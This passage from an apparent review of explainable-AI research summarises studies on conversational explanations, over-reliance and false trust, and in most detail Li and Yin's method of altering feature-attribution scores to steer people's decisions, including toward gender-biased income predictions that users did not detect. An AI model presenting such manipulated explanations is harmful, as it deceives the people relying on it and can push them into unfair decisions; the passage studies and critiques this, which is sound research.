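In a conversation, users can ask about whatever puzzles them, so the system does not have to estimate their beliefs in advance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. He and colleagues suspect that both interfaces made people overestimate how deeply they understood the system.

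Whether an explanation helps also depends on what people already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped participants' answers by their familiarity with each problem. When participants knew the solution, they judged the AI's answers most accurately if they saw no explanation. When they could not solve the problem, explanations improved their accuracy. A tool that could distinguish these cases might show explanations only when they would help, but the experiment did not adapt its explanations to the user.

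General information about language models may have little effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on health questions in which an explanation of how language models work had no significant effect on people's trust or on their confidence in deciding whether to rely on the models. The experiment did not test an explanation fitted to users' beliefs, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

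Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared ordinary explanations with ones fitted to people's reactions rather than their beliefs. They collected decisions from 42 to 80 people on each of four tasks, such as judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 or would commit another crime. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the feature attribution shown with it. The network predicted these decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

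Next, a program searched for attribution scores that would make people most likely to reach a chosen decision. The only restriction was that

sum of the altered scores must have the same sign as the AI's recommendation

The search started from random scores and used no information about how the AI had reached its recommendation. In an invented example, the AI predicts a high income for a woman, mainly because of her education (+0.5) and partly because of her working hours (+0.2). The program could change these scores to +0.7 and −0.6. Their sum is still positive, as the rule requires, but they now make her hours appear to count against her, and a person who sees them may predict a low income.

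When Li and Yin aimed for better decisions, the altered explanations significantly improved people's performance in most of the tasks. When they aimed for biased decisions, such as predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, people's decisions became significantly less fair. People generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations in either case.

The explanations that led to better decisions did not accurately describe the system, and the same program could also steer people towards worse decisions. Requiring every statement to be true, as model reconciliation does, would rule out the altered scores, but would still allow the program to select which true facts to present.
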